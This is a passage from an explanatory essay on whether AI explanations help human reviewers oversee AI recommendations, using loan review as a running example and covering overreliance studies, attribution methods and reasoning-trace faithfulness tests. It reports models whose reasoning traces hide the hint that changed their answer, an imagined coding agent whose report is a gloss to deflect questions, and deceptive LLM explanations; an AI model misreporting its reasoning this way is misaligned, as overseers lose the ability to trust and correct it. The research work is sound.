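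Participants also overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five, a perfect check adds an average of 10 cents with the high bonus and 0.2 cents with the low one. At the studies' usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts pay for 30 seconds and about half a second of checking. Participants did not know the AI's error rate and some enjoyed the mazes, so nobody will have used these exact figures to decide how long to check.

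The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with an unexplained suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explained one. The researchers adjusted the lower amount to find where participants had no preference between the two. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

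Together the studies are good evidence that overreliance depends partly on effort and reward, which designers and employers can change. They are weaker evidence about the explanations that overseers receive in practice. When an explanation shows a path going through a wall, anyone can see that the AI's route is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they deliberately chose perfect explanations, and that methods such as feature attribution do not necessarily tell users whether a prediction is correct.

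### When the answer itself is unclear

Many decisions involve little reading but are hard because more than one answer seems plausible, unlike a large maze, which takes patience but has one right exit. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied this kind of decision by asking 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw which words had counted most for and against it.

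The researchers measured the difficulty of a biography by how far people disagreed about it without AI help. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

With five options, a can't fall below 0.2, so d runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when answers are split evenly, as if people were guessing. Among the biographies the AI got wrong, d ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where only about 47% did.

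On the easiest biographies, people who saw explanations agreed with the AI's wrong suggestion less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with explanations agreed with the AI slightly more often. The interaction between explanation and difficulty was significant for agreement (p = 0.039), but not for accuracy, where it was in the same direction (p = 0.118). When the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the two conditions did not differ significantly in any group. The evidence that the benefit shrinks with difficulty is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that explanations do harm on hard cases is weak.

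Zhang and colleagues had not expected explanations to matter on easy biographies, since people could do those without help. But wrong suggestions misled people even there, and highlighted words reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. They think people who already have a good idea of the answer can see that the highlighted words do not support the AI's wrong answer, while people torn between "physician" and "surgeon" have no clear answer of their own to check the words against. They reached this interpretation after seeing the data, which came from one task and one style of explanation, so it needs to be tested separately.

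An earlier study is consistent with this. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested several kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and predicting what type of forest covers a piece of land. They held that a good explanation should help people understand the AI, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, showing how much each feature contributed led to more appropriate reliance on the reoffending task, which participants knew more about, but not on the forest task. Most people have some idea of how a long criminal record affects the chance of reoffending, but few know whether a hillside's altitude makes spruce or pine more likely.

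### Explanations that let people verify the answer

The maze and biography results seem to contradict each other, since explanations helped with hard mazes but with easy biographies. In both cases, though, the explanation made the AI's answer easier for people to verify. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed that explanations in general improve appropriate reliance only when they let people verify that the AI is correct.

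| Task and explanation | What checking the AI's answer requires | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted path | Looking for a wall across the path | Less overreliance |
| Large maze, written directions | Following every step on the maze | No difference |
| Small maze, highlighted path | About as much work as solving the maze | No difference |
| Clear biography, highlighted words | Comparing the words with an answer the reader already has | Less agreement with the AI |
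| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Evidence that the highlights do not supply | Benefit disappears |
| Logic question, written argument | Working through the logic of the question | Lower accuracy |

The refused loan application contains an example of each kind. If the explanation links the car loan to the final instalment in the bank statements, the reviewer can check the debt figure against independent evidence in a few seconds.

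The same explanation shows that the system added 8 points of risk because the applicant is new to her job. The reviewer can confirm from the file that the job is new, but she can't tell whether that should add 8 points rather than 3 or 15, because the answer depends on how thousands of other borrowers behaved. If the system gives job changes too much weight, and this applicant moved to a better-paid and more secure job, the explanation accurately shows the wrong number. The reviewer has no way to notice the error from the explanation, so she can only accept the number or go by her own instinct.

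This condition may also explain why the type of explanation matters so little in Haag's averages. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* describes an experiment in which 501 people made decisions about mushrooms with help from an AI that classified them. Some saw a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI, some saw concepts it had detected, and others saw the most similar mushrooms among its examples. The similar examples improved decisions most, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations worked particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. A photograph of another mushroom lets people compare features such as the shape of the cap, whereas a heat map shows only where the AI found its evidence. For loan applications, seeing four similar borrowers might not help people tell whether the AI is right.

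A developer can apply the condition before running any experiment by asking what a reviewer would see on the screen if the recommendation were wrong. If the display would look much the same as for a right recommendation, the explanation is unlikely to help the reviewer catch the error. The condition is less useful for predicting how large a benefit will be. None of these experiments measured verifiability separately and varied it across realistic tasks, and when an explanation fails, it is easy to decide afterwards that people could not verify it.

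### What a single session cannot show

Participants in these experiments were newcomers who worked for about 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues' sessions averaged 13 minutes for the reviews and 16 for the logic questions, and Zhang and colleagues' lasted just over 16. In the test phase of the first maze study, people did either 30 small and medium mazes or 15 large ones, so those with the large mazes saw only three wrong suggestions. A loan officer who reviews 60 files a day, 5% of them with a wrong recommendation, would see three wrong recommendations a day and several hundred a year.

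That much practice could make explanations more useful. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) argues that an important factor in reliance is how people reconcile the AI's information with their own intuition, which may come from domain knowledge, earlier experience of the task or recognising patterns. An experienced officer has more of all three than someone new to the task. Bansal and colleagues describe a healthcare case in which expertise helped. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia came with an explanation of its overall rules, and medical experts saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk. They immediately suspected that the model had learned a spurious pattern, which a layperson might have accepted. The experts were inspecting the model as a whole, which Gaube and colleagues call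 systemic oversight, and had no patients waiting for a decision.

Practice could also make people less attentive, and we can't tell from the pooled evidence which effect is stronger. To keep the results comparable, Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support. Haag also excluded studies that gave explanations only after the task, though people might learn from those explanations for next time. These exclusions were reasonable for estimating an average effect on accuracy, but they mean that the average doesn't measure learning.

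AI errors were also far more common in the experiments than they will be for many overseers. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, 20% of the mazes in the first study and 26% of the biographies in Zhang and colleagues' study. The bank's AI is wrong 5% of the time. By the formula above, a check that takes the same effort is worth a quarter as much at the bank as in the mazes, unless a correct decision matters more to the loan officer than 50 cents did to the participants.

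Learning from experience also requires finding out which decisions were wrong. The maze researchers told participants this only during training, and Zhang and colleagues never told theirs. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer, and some quickly changed their behaviour. One person stopped taking the AI's advice on book reviews after two wrong answers. Another, who had misjudged several beer reviews alone, began to follow the AI every time. Loan officers get much less feedback, especially about applicants they refuse. The bank will eventually see the missed payments on a bad loan, but a good applicant who is refused never gets the chance to repay, and the officer may hear nothing more unless the applicant complains.

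## How can an explanation make a reviewer's judgement worse?

A loan reviewer who sees only "refuse" and "31%" has to open the file to find out why. If the screen also shows a paragraph about heavy debts and a recent job change, she already has a reason and may not look for another. An explanation like this can harm her judgement in several ways. It can anchor her, because she reads it before forming her own view. She may assume it is correct because it is fluent and coherent. She may learn a false rule from it and apply that rule to other files. It can also draw her attention to something that has little bearing on whether the recommendation is right.

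These problems need different remedies. The bank may weaken the anchor by hiding the paragraph until she has formed a view, but she can still learn a false rule from it when she reads it afterwards.

### A field experiment with 228 screeners

MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose, receives hundreds of applications a year and screens them to decide which deserve a closer look. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this first screening, in which 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions on 48 applications. The experiment had three conditions: no AI, an AI's recommendation to pass or fail the application, and the same recommendation with a written rationale.

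The applications were real entries to a competition on global health equity. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were community volunteers, and that each worked under two of the three conditions. The language model GPT-4 wrote the rationales, which were plausible justifications for its recommendations. Lane and colleagues stress that the rationales offered no real insight into how the model had reached those recommendations.

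Four human experts provided the benchmark. A false positive was an application that a screener passed but the experts would have rejected, and a false negative was the reverse. The benchmark measures agreement with the experts, since nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

Seeing the AI's recommendation, even without a rationale, made screeners much more likely to agree with it. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 revision of the study, reports that screeners who never saw the recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time, while those who saw them agreed about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale.

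The rationale mattered most when the AI recommended rejection. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast interview, co-author Charles Ayoubi describes applications that experts rated highly but the AI recommended rejecting. Screeners overrode the AI 80% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, but 40% of the time when they also saw its rationale.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
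|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 54% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Overrides of the AI's mistaken rejections | – | 80% | 40% |
| Decision quality, 2025 version | baseline | better than no AI | better than no AI, no better than recommendation only |
| Decision quality, 2026 revision | baseline | better than no AI | no improvement |

In the first two rows, overrides halved while overall agreement hardly changed, perhaps because mistaken rejections were a small share of all recommendations. In the earlier version, rationales made no significant difference when the AI recommended passing an application or rejected it on objective grounds. When the AI rejected an application on subjective grounds, screeners who saw rationales followed it 12 percentage points more often. If a quarter of all recommendations were subjective rejections, overall agreement would rise by only 3 points.

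Okoone reports that rationales also led screeners to let through fewer weak projects (false positives) and turn away substantially more good ones (false negatives).

The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than screeners with no AI. In the 2025 conference version, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI outperformed human-only screening. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the 2026 revision's finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". The revision is more recent, but neither Wright nor Okoone gives the size of the difference or its margin of error, and a small improvement can easily gain or lose statistical significance when researchers revise an analysis. In both versions, adding a rationale made decisions no better than the recommendation alone.

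### Less discerning, or only slower to object?

Ayoubi reports that the screeners' hit rate on mistaken rejections fell from 80% to 40%. He does not mention how often they overrode correct rejections, which we would also need to know to tell whether they had become less discerning.

Suppose screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode 30% of the AI's correct rejections. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they tell wrong rejections from correct ones, would be 1.37. If rationales cut that 30% to 5%, d′ would stay at about 1.4, and the screeners would only have become more reluctant to object. If rationales cut it to 20%, d′ would fall to 0.59, less than half its original value.

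The pattern of errors suggests that the screeners' criterion shifted at least somewhat. Screeners who pass fewer weak projects are probably overriding fewer correct rejections, as well as fewer mistaken ones. Quality did not improve, which could mean that they also lost sensitivity, but too large a shift in criterion can cancel an improvement by itself. So the experiment gives good evidence that narratives made people less willing to object to a rejection, but it doesn't show whether narratives also made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

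Either way, the fall in overrides is a problem for anyone relying on reviewers to catch such errors. The experts rated these applications highly, so the mistakes should have been among the easier ones to spot, and most screeners did spot them when they had no rationale to read.

### Reading a rationale before forming a view

A recommendation can anchor a reviewer even without an explanation. The recommendation raised agreement from 54% to about 75%, and part of that rise may have been sensible, since screeners who see a fairly good adviser's advice should agree with it more often than screeners who don't. Anchoring becomes a problem when the advice is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites several experiments in which people who received a wrong suggestion made worse decisions, on average, than they would have made without the AI, and explanations did not remove this effect. The paper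 connects the effect to dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and reason carefully only some of the time.

A rationale can strengthen the anchor by directing where the reviewer looks. Our loan reviewer reads that the applicant's debts are high, opens the credit file, and finds €11,000 of debt. She takes this as confirmation, but the AI took its figure from the same outdated file. Without the explanation, she might have read the bank statements first and noticed the final car payment.

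There are signs of this in the MIT Solve study. Wright quotes the revised paper's conclusion that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In the earlier version, Lane and colleagues used mouse tracking to see how closely screeners engaged with the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if the AI gave a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed bad reasons. But Lane and colleagues acknowledge that screeners who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to justify overruling it, so the tracking data can't show whether the doubt or the closer reading came first.

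None of these results separates anchoring from deference to the AI. An experiment could separate them by giving all reviewers the same rationale and varying only whether they read it before or after recording their own view. Recording a view first is also the obvious remedy, though it adds work to every file.

### When a coherent account passes for a correct one

Language models write well whether or not they are right. A person who explains something badly has often misunderstood it, so we are used to treating a clear explanation as a sign of knowledge. Clear prose from a model is much weaker evidence of knowledge. Okoone calls the result an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which the reviewer feels that she understands why the recommendation is correct when she has only read a persuasive case for it.

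Lane and colleagues found that screeners' agreement depended on how persuasive the narratives were and how consistent they were across the criteria for judging an application. That consistency would be stronger evidence if separate people had assessed each criterion, but a single model wrote every assessment, so it could repeat one misunderstanding of the project under every heading. Similarly, the loan reviewer may read that the applicant's debts are high, her repayments are heavy and her budget is tight, and count these as three separate reasons when they all come from the same wrong number.

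The narratives had their effect on the subjective criteria, where a screener has the least to check them against. A screener can see whether an application includes a required item, but has to judge whether the idea is promising enough, and a confident paragraph may settle that judgement. Experience with the platform did not protect people, since experts and community screeners responded to the AI in much the same way.

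In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

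The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. They did change how often people followed the AI, but not in the order the researchers had predicted. People followed it significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was smaller with a somewhat persuasive explanation and tapered off with an extremely persuasive one. The extremely persuasive version used exaggerated and manipulative language, which readers may have recognised as a sales pitch, and it also slowed them down. If the finding carries over to a bank, a calm explanation in the house style would be a greater risk than a pushy one, because its tone would not put the reviewer on guard.

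Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at correct and incorrect predictions. With explanations, people's reliance on incorrect predictions rose as much as their reliance on correct ones, and in some cases more. The researchers interpret this as reduced discernment, though they present the analysis as exploratory. A shift of criterion could produce much the same pattern, because it can narrow the gap between the two rates without any loss of sensitivity. For example, the wary and trusting loan reviewers described earlier were equally discerning, but the share of wrong recommendations they flagged exceeded the share of right ones by 50 points for the wary reviewer and 36 for the trusting one.

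The blog article *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself in fluent prose, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first presented their findings as a "Persuasion Paradox", but in August 2026 they changed the title and reported that differences in catching errors across their four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The difference may well be real, since the p-value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the study only weakly supports a general claim that fluent explanations more than halve the number of errors people catch.

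Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 healthcare practitioners to assess chest X-rays with an AI's advice. The advice was explained with text, with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or with both. Text explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding a saliency map reduced it. One plausible reason is that a sentence about fluid in the left lung doesn't show where the AI found its evidence. If a map highlights the patient's shoulder, the practitioner has a reason to doubt the sentence.

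### What people learn from wrong explanations

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is right. Suppose the AI correctly recommends refusing an applicant who has missed four payments, but the explanation gives his recent job change as the main reason. The reviewer confirms the refusal, which won't count as an error. But she may now believe that a recent job change is a strong sign of default, and hold one against the next applicant.

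In *Don't be Fooled*, a study with 160 participants, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) describe a misinformation effect from incorrect explanations. Participants who received them alongside correct AI advice learned flawed ways of reasoning about the task and performed it worse once they no longer had the AI's help. The explanations impaired their procedural knowledge, meaning their knowledge of how to do the task, so the damage could extend to cases the AI had never explained. Incorrect explanations also lowered performance while people and the AI were working together.

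To oversee an AI, a reviewer needs her own standard for judging it. If she learns that standard from the AI's explanations, she will tend to share its mistakes and so miss them. A bank could detect this problem by occasionally giving reviewers old files without AI help and comparing their results over time. Counting overrides would not reveal it, because the count would fall whether reviewers adopted the AI's errors or the AI improved.

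Explanations designed to mislead are a separate danger. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A deceptive explanation can use whatever readers find convincing because it doesn't have to fit the facts. Most explanations at a bank would be honest attempts, so the misinformation study is closer to the bank's situation than Danry's experiment is. But it is a single study, and it doesn't show how long officers who see thousands of files would keep following a false rule, or how much feedback they would need to unlearn it.

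### Cues that do not bear on accuracy

Explanations can also make people object for bad reasons. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. As ScienceBlog describes the experiment, an AI predicted from short online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. Some explanations highlighted gender-related words that had influenced the prediction, such as "she", and others highlighted job-related words.

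According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The suspicion was reasonable, since a system shouldn't infer that someone is a schoolteacher because she is a woman, but she may still be one. Participants used the highlighted word to judge the individual answer, when it was evidence about the quality of the system.

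Highlighting job-related words had the opposite effect, because it made the AI's reasoning look respectable and participants were more willing to leave its stereotyped errors in place. A system can reproduce a stereotype through words that look relevant, for instance if biographies of women mention "children" or "classroom" more often, so the absence of "she" from the explanation didn't guarantee that the AI was fair. Whether the overrides made outcomes fairer depended on which words the explanation highlighted. The loan reviewer would face the same problem if the bank removed gender from the explanation while the AI continued to penalise part-time work.

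In signal detection terms, the reviewer's criterion for objecting shifts from file to file. She objects more readily when she sees a suspicious word and less readily when she doesn't. Her overall rate of objections may stay the same, but if the word is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the extra objections are no more likely to catch a wrong answer than random ones.

Numbers in an explanation can mislead people, just as words can. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study on peer-to-peer lending, tested explanations that showed the expected result of each choice, such as the profit from making a loan. Participants followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with feature-based explanations and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. A forecast profit of €900 looks like an additional reason to lend,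 even though it depends on the AI's own prediction that the borrower will repay and is wrong if that prediction is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that information about bias can help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to fictional men and women, black and white, so any difference in how participants treated the groups would reflect bias. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of the AI's ethnic bias. With the display, they showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone.

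The display may not have caused most of that improvement. The researchers had balanced the recommendations, so following them would have reduced bias anyway, and adding the display improved fairness only marginally over the recommendations alone. They also generated the bias figures at random instead of measuring a real system. The display may therefore have reminded people to be fair, which is useful but different from helping them recognise which recommendations are biased.

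### Were the explanations just bad?

A defender of explanations can object that several of these experiments used poor ones. Spitzer and colleagues made some of theirs wrong on purpose, Marusich and colleagues asked a model to exaggerate, and the MIT Solve study used GPT-4, which was well behind the best models by the time the revised paper appeared. Kayser and colleagues' data support part of this objection. In their study, how useful an explanation was depended on how much correct information it contained and how well this matched the correctness of the advice. Explanations helped most when they were sound for right advice and visibly faulty for wrong advice.

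The clearest success comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In one of its experiments, non-experts inspected product images with the help of an AI's quality scores, and some also saw heat maps of the areas that looked defective. Unlike most of the studies above, the paper reports how people responded both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

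| Non-experts inspecting products | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| Accurate AI scores followed | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Approximate d′ | 1.9 | 2.5 |

People with heat maps overruled more wrong predictions and fewer right ones, so they became more discerning, which a shift of criterion can't explain. (The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages as if those described one person.) Heat maps suit this task because they show the inspector where to look, and she can then see for herself whether there is a scratch.

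Improving the prose of a rationale would not have the same effect, because better writing makes both right and wrong recommendations more convincing. GPT-4's age is therefore a weaker reason to discount the results than it seems. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the flaws in its rationales for the remaining ones might be harder to spot. Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with output from more recent models and did not expect substantially different results, though they haven't tested this on people.

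Another defence is that an organisation may want its reviewers to be more cautious. Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers themselves name quality control, compliance screening and fraud detection as tasks where narratives could usefully support conservative decisions. In an invented example, narratives lead a bank's reviewers to refuse 30 more bad loans and 10 more good ones per thousand applications. If a bad loan costs the bank €6,000 and a good one earns it €900, the bank gains €171,000. The same shift could do more harm than good at MIT Solve, which is looking for a few exceptional projects.

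The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the harm to the ten good applicants who are refused. Being cautious about applicants is also different from being cautious about the AI. Screeners with narratives were stricter towards projects because they were less willing to question the AI's rejections, and a reviewer who no longer questions rejections isn't overseeing them. If the bank wants to refuse more loans, it can lower its limit from a 20% risk of default to 15%, which is simpler and visible to everyone. The experiment shows that narratives can lead screeners to reject more, but it didn't test fraud detection, so it isn't evidence that narratives would improve it.

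The strongest defence of explanations is that well-matched ones help, as the heat maps and some of the explanations in the clinical study did. But the explanations have to be well matched on the files where the AI is wrong, and neither the bank nor the reviewer can pick out those files in advance. A model that writes a rationale for whatever it has just recommended is not particularly likely to write a worse one when the recommendation is wrong.

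## Are explanations and reasoning traces true to what the system did?

Suppose a loan applicant has high debts and a new job. The bank's model recommends refusal and gives those two reasons. But his postcode was the deciding factor, and the model would have recommended approval if he had lived two streets away. The reviewer can confirm both facts and still not know why the model recommended refusal.

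The rationale is plausible but unfaithful, because it does not reflect what produced the recommendation. The feature attribution that traced the earlier refusal to €11,000 of debt was faithful even though the figure was wrong, because the system did use it. A faithful explanation of a mistake can help the reviewer find the cause.

A language model can write an unfaithful rationale without any intent to deceive. It generates the rationale the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the rationale matches the computation behind the recommendation. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, imagines two coding agents that both report settling a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. Their reports use the same sentence, but one is a true account and the other is a gloss that heads off further questions. A reader can tell them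 apart only by examining the change and the reason for it. If the agent kept the newer version because the older one referred to a component that no longer exists, the reader can check this by opening the older version.

Researchers test faithfulness in much the same way. They change something that should matter, and see whether the output and the explanation change together.

### How a feature attribution is calculated

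Integrated Gradients is a common attribution method that compares a case with a baseline and divides the difference in the model's output among the features. For example, a toy model could have two features, debt (D) and job newness (N). D is measured in thousands of euros, and N runs from 0 for a long-established job to 1 for a brand-new one.

risk (%) = 5 + D + D × N

Each €1,000 of debt adds one percentage point of risk, or two if the job is brand new. The baseline is someone with no debt and an established job, whose risk is 5%. An applicant with €10,000 of debt and a brand-new job has a risk of 25%, so the method has 20 points to divide.

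It moves from the baseline to the applicant in a straight line, raising both features together, and measures how steeply risk responds to each feature along the way. The score for feature j is

score_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

where x is the applicant, b is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. For debt, the slope is 1 + N, which climbs from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. Multiplying by the change in debt gives 15 points. For the job, the slope is D, which climbs from 0 to 10 and averages 5, so the score is 5 points. The scores add up to the full 20, a property known as completeness. SHAP, another common method, averages what each feature adds over every order in which the features could be introduced. Here it also gives 15 and 5.

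The calculation is correct but easy to misread. Without debts, the applicant's risk would be 5%, because the job matters in this model only when there is debt. A reviewer who sees "debt: 15 points" may conclude that his risk would then be 10%. An established job would cut his risk by 10 points, not 5. The two features produce 10 of the points jointly, and the method has to divide those between them.

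### Methods that disagree

Another method multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the applicant's position. In the toy model it gives 20 points for debt and 10 for the job. These scores differ from the previous ones only in scale, but methods can also disagree about which features matter and in which direction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards denial in the first explanation and against it in the second.

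In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A loan officer is unlikely to do better, and will usually see only the method the developer chose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 follow-up, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. Developers could then control how much the methods disagree. More agreement would spare the reviewer some confusion, but two methods can agree and both describe the model poorly.

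A more direct check is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps, replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. This erases what the classifier learned, so a map of its reasons should change completely. Some methods passed, but others produced maps that looked much the same as before, because they were largely tracing the edges in the image. A radiologist could find such a map convincing, since the features that matter in a scan are often at edges.

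### What an attribution score cannot guarantee

People often use feature attributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether paying off some debt would lower the predicted risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large class of methods and models, attribution scores alone can't guarantee a better answer than guessing.

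Suppose two models predict risk from debt alone, and both predict a 12% risk at no debt and at €11,000 of debt. Completeness requires both models' debt scores at €11,000 to be zero, because the prediction is the same as at no debt. Yet around €11,000, the first model's prediction might rise by 2 points per €1,000 of added debt while the second's falls by 2 points. An applicant who pays off €1,000 would then lower his predicted risk under the first model and raise it under the second, even though his debt score was zero in both.

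The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours that someone might want to tell apart. It treats reading the scores as a test, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate like those of a loan reviewer. Whatever rule the reader applies to the scores, the hit rate it can guarantee across all the models in question is no higher than the false-alarm rate it risks. The result depends on three conditions:

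- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.
- The feature can vary around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The family of models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks are, but a linear scoring formula is not.

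A bank with a linear scorecard can therefore read its attributions fairly directly. For neural networks, the theorem rules out only a guarantee, so attributions might still work better on real networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing when used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the feature mattered locally at all. Simpler methods that use only the slope near the case sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

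They recommend defining the question first and then testing the model directly to answer it. If the reviewer wants to know whether the debt figure matters, the bank can rerun the application with debts of €10,000, €9,000 and so on, and show her the results. This takes more computation, but it answers her question.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later presented an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and argued that scoring groups of features together can avoid the problem. For the toy model, that would mean reporting 20 points for "debt and new job" without dividing them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features move together, as total debt and monthly repayments do, and includes a computer-checked proof. Several equally accurate models may rely more on one feature or the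 other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can flip when the bank retrains its system. Using a ranking that never flips would misdescribe some of the models.

Despite these limits, an attribution score can still help a loan reviewer if it leads her to open the page with the wrong debt figure, even if 14 points was not the right number. The limits matter more to someone who uses attributions to certify that the system ignores postcodes, because a score near zero does not establish that.

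### The hint test for reasoning traces

A reasoning trace has no formula behind it, so researchers test its faithfulness by experiment. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
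2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In most cases where a hint changed the answer, the trace contained a different justification.

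Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, which produced 10,276 switched answers. The rates were higher than in the earlier study and varied widely. The table shows results for seven of the twelve models, using two methods of judging the same traces. In the first method, a language model judged whether the trace depended on the hint. In the second, software first searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three language models judged only the traces with no match.

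| Model | Acknowledged the hint (single judge) | Acknowledged the hint (word search, then panel) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 30.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |
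| All twelve models | 69.7% | 82.6% | 12.9 |

Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment, so it would be wrong to read the rise as progress. The last column shows how much the standard matters. Qwen3.5-27B looks almost perfectly faithful if a passing mention is enough, but in nearly a third of its switched answers the judge did not find that the trace relied on the hint. A trace can mention the professor's opinion, claim to set it aside, and still arrive at his answer.

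Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged hints from an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time and hints about the automated grader 77.7%. They acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5%. The hints they acknowledged less often are more relevant to a bank, where a file is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key but may well contain a branch manager's opinion or a note of last year's decision.

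Neither a model's size nor the length of its traces predicted faithfulness well. The number of active parameters explained about 7% of the variation between models, and the model with the longest traces ranked tenth of twelve.

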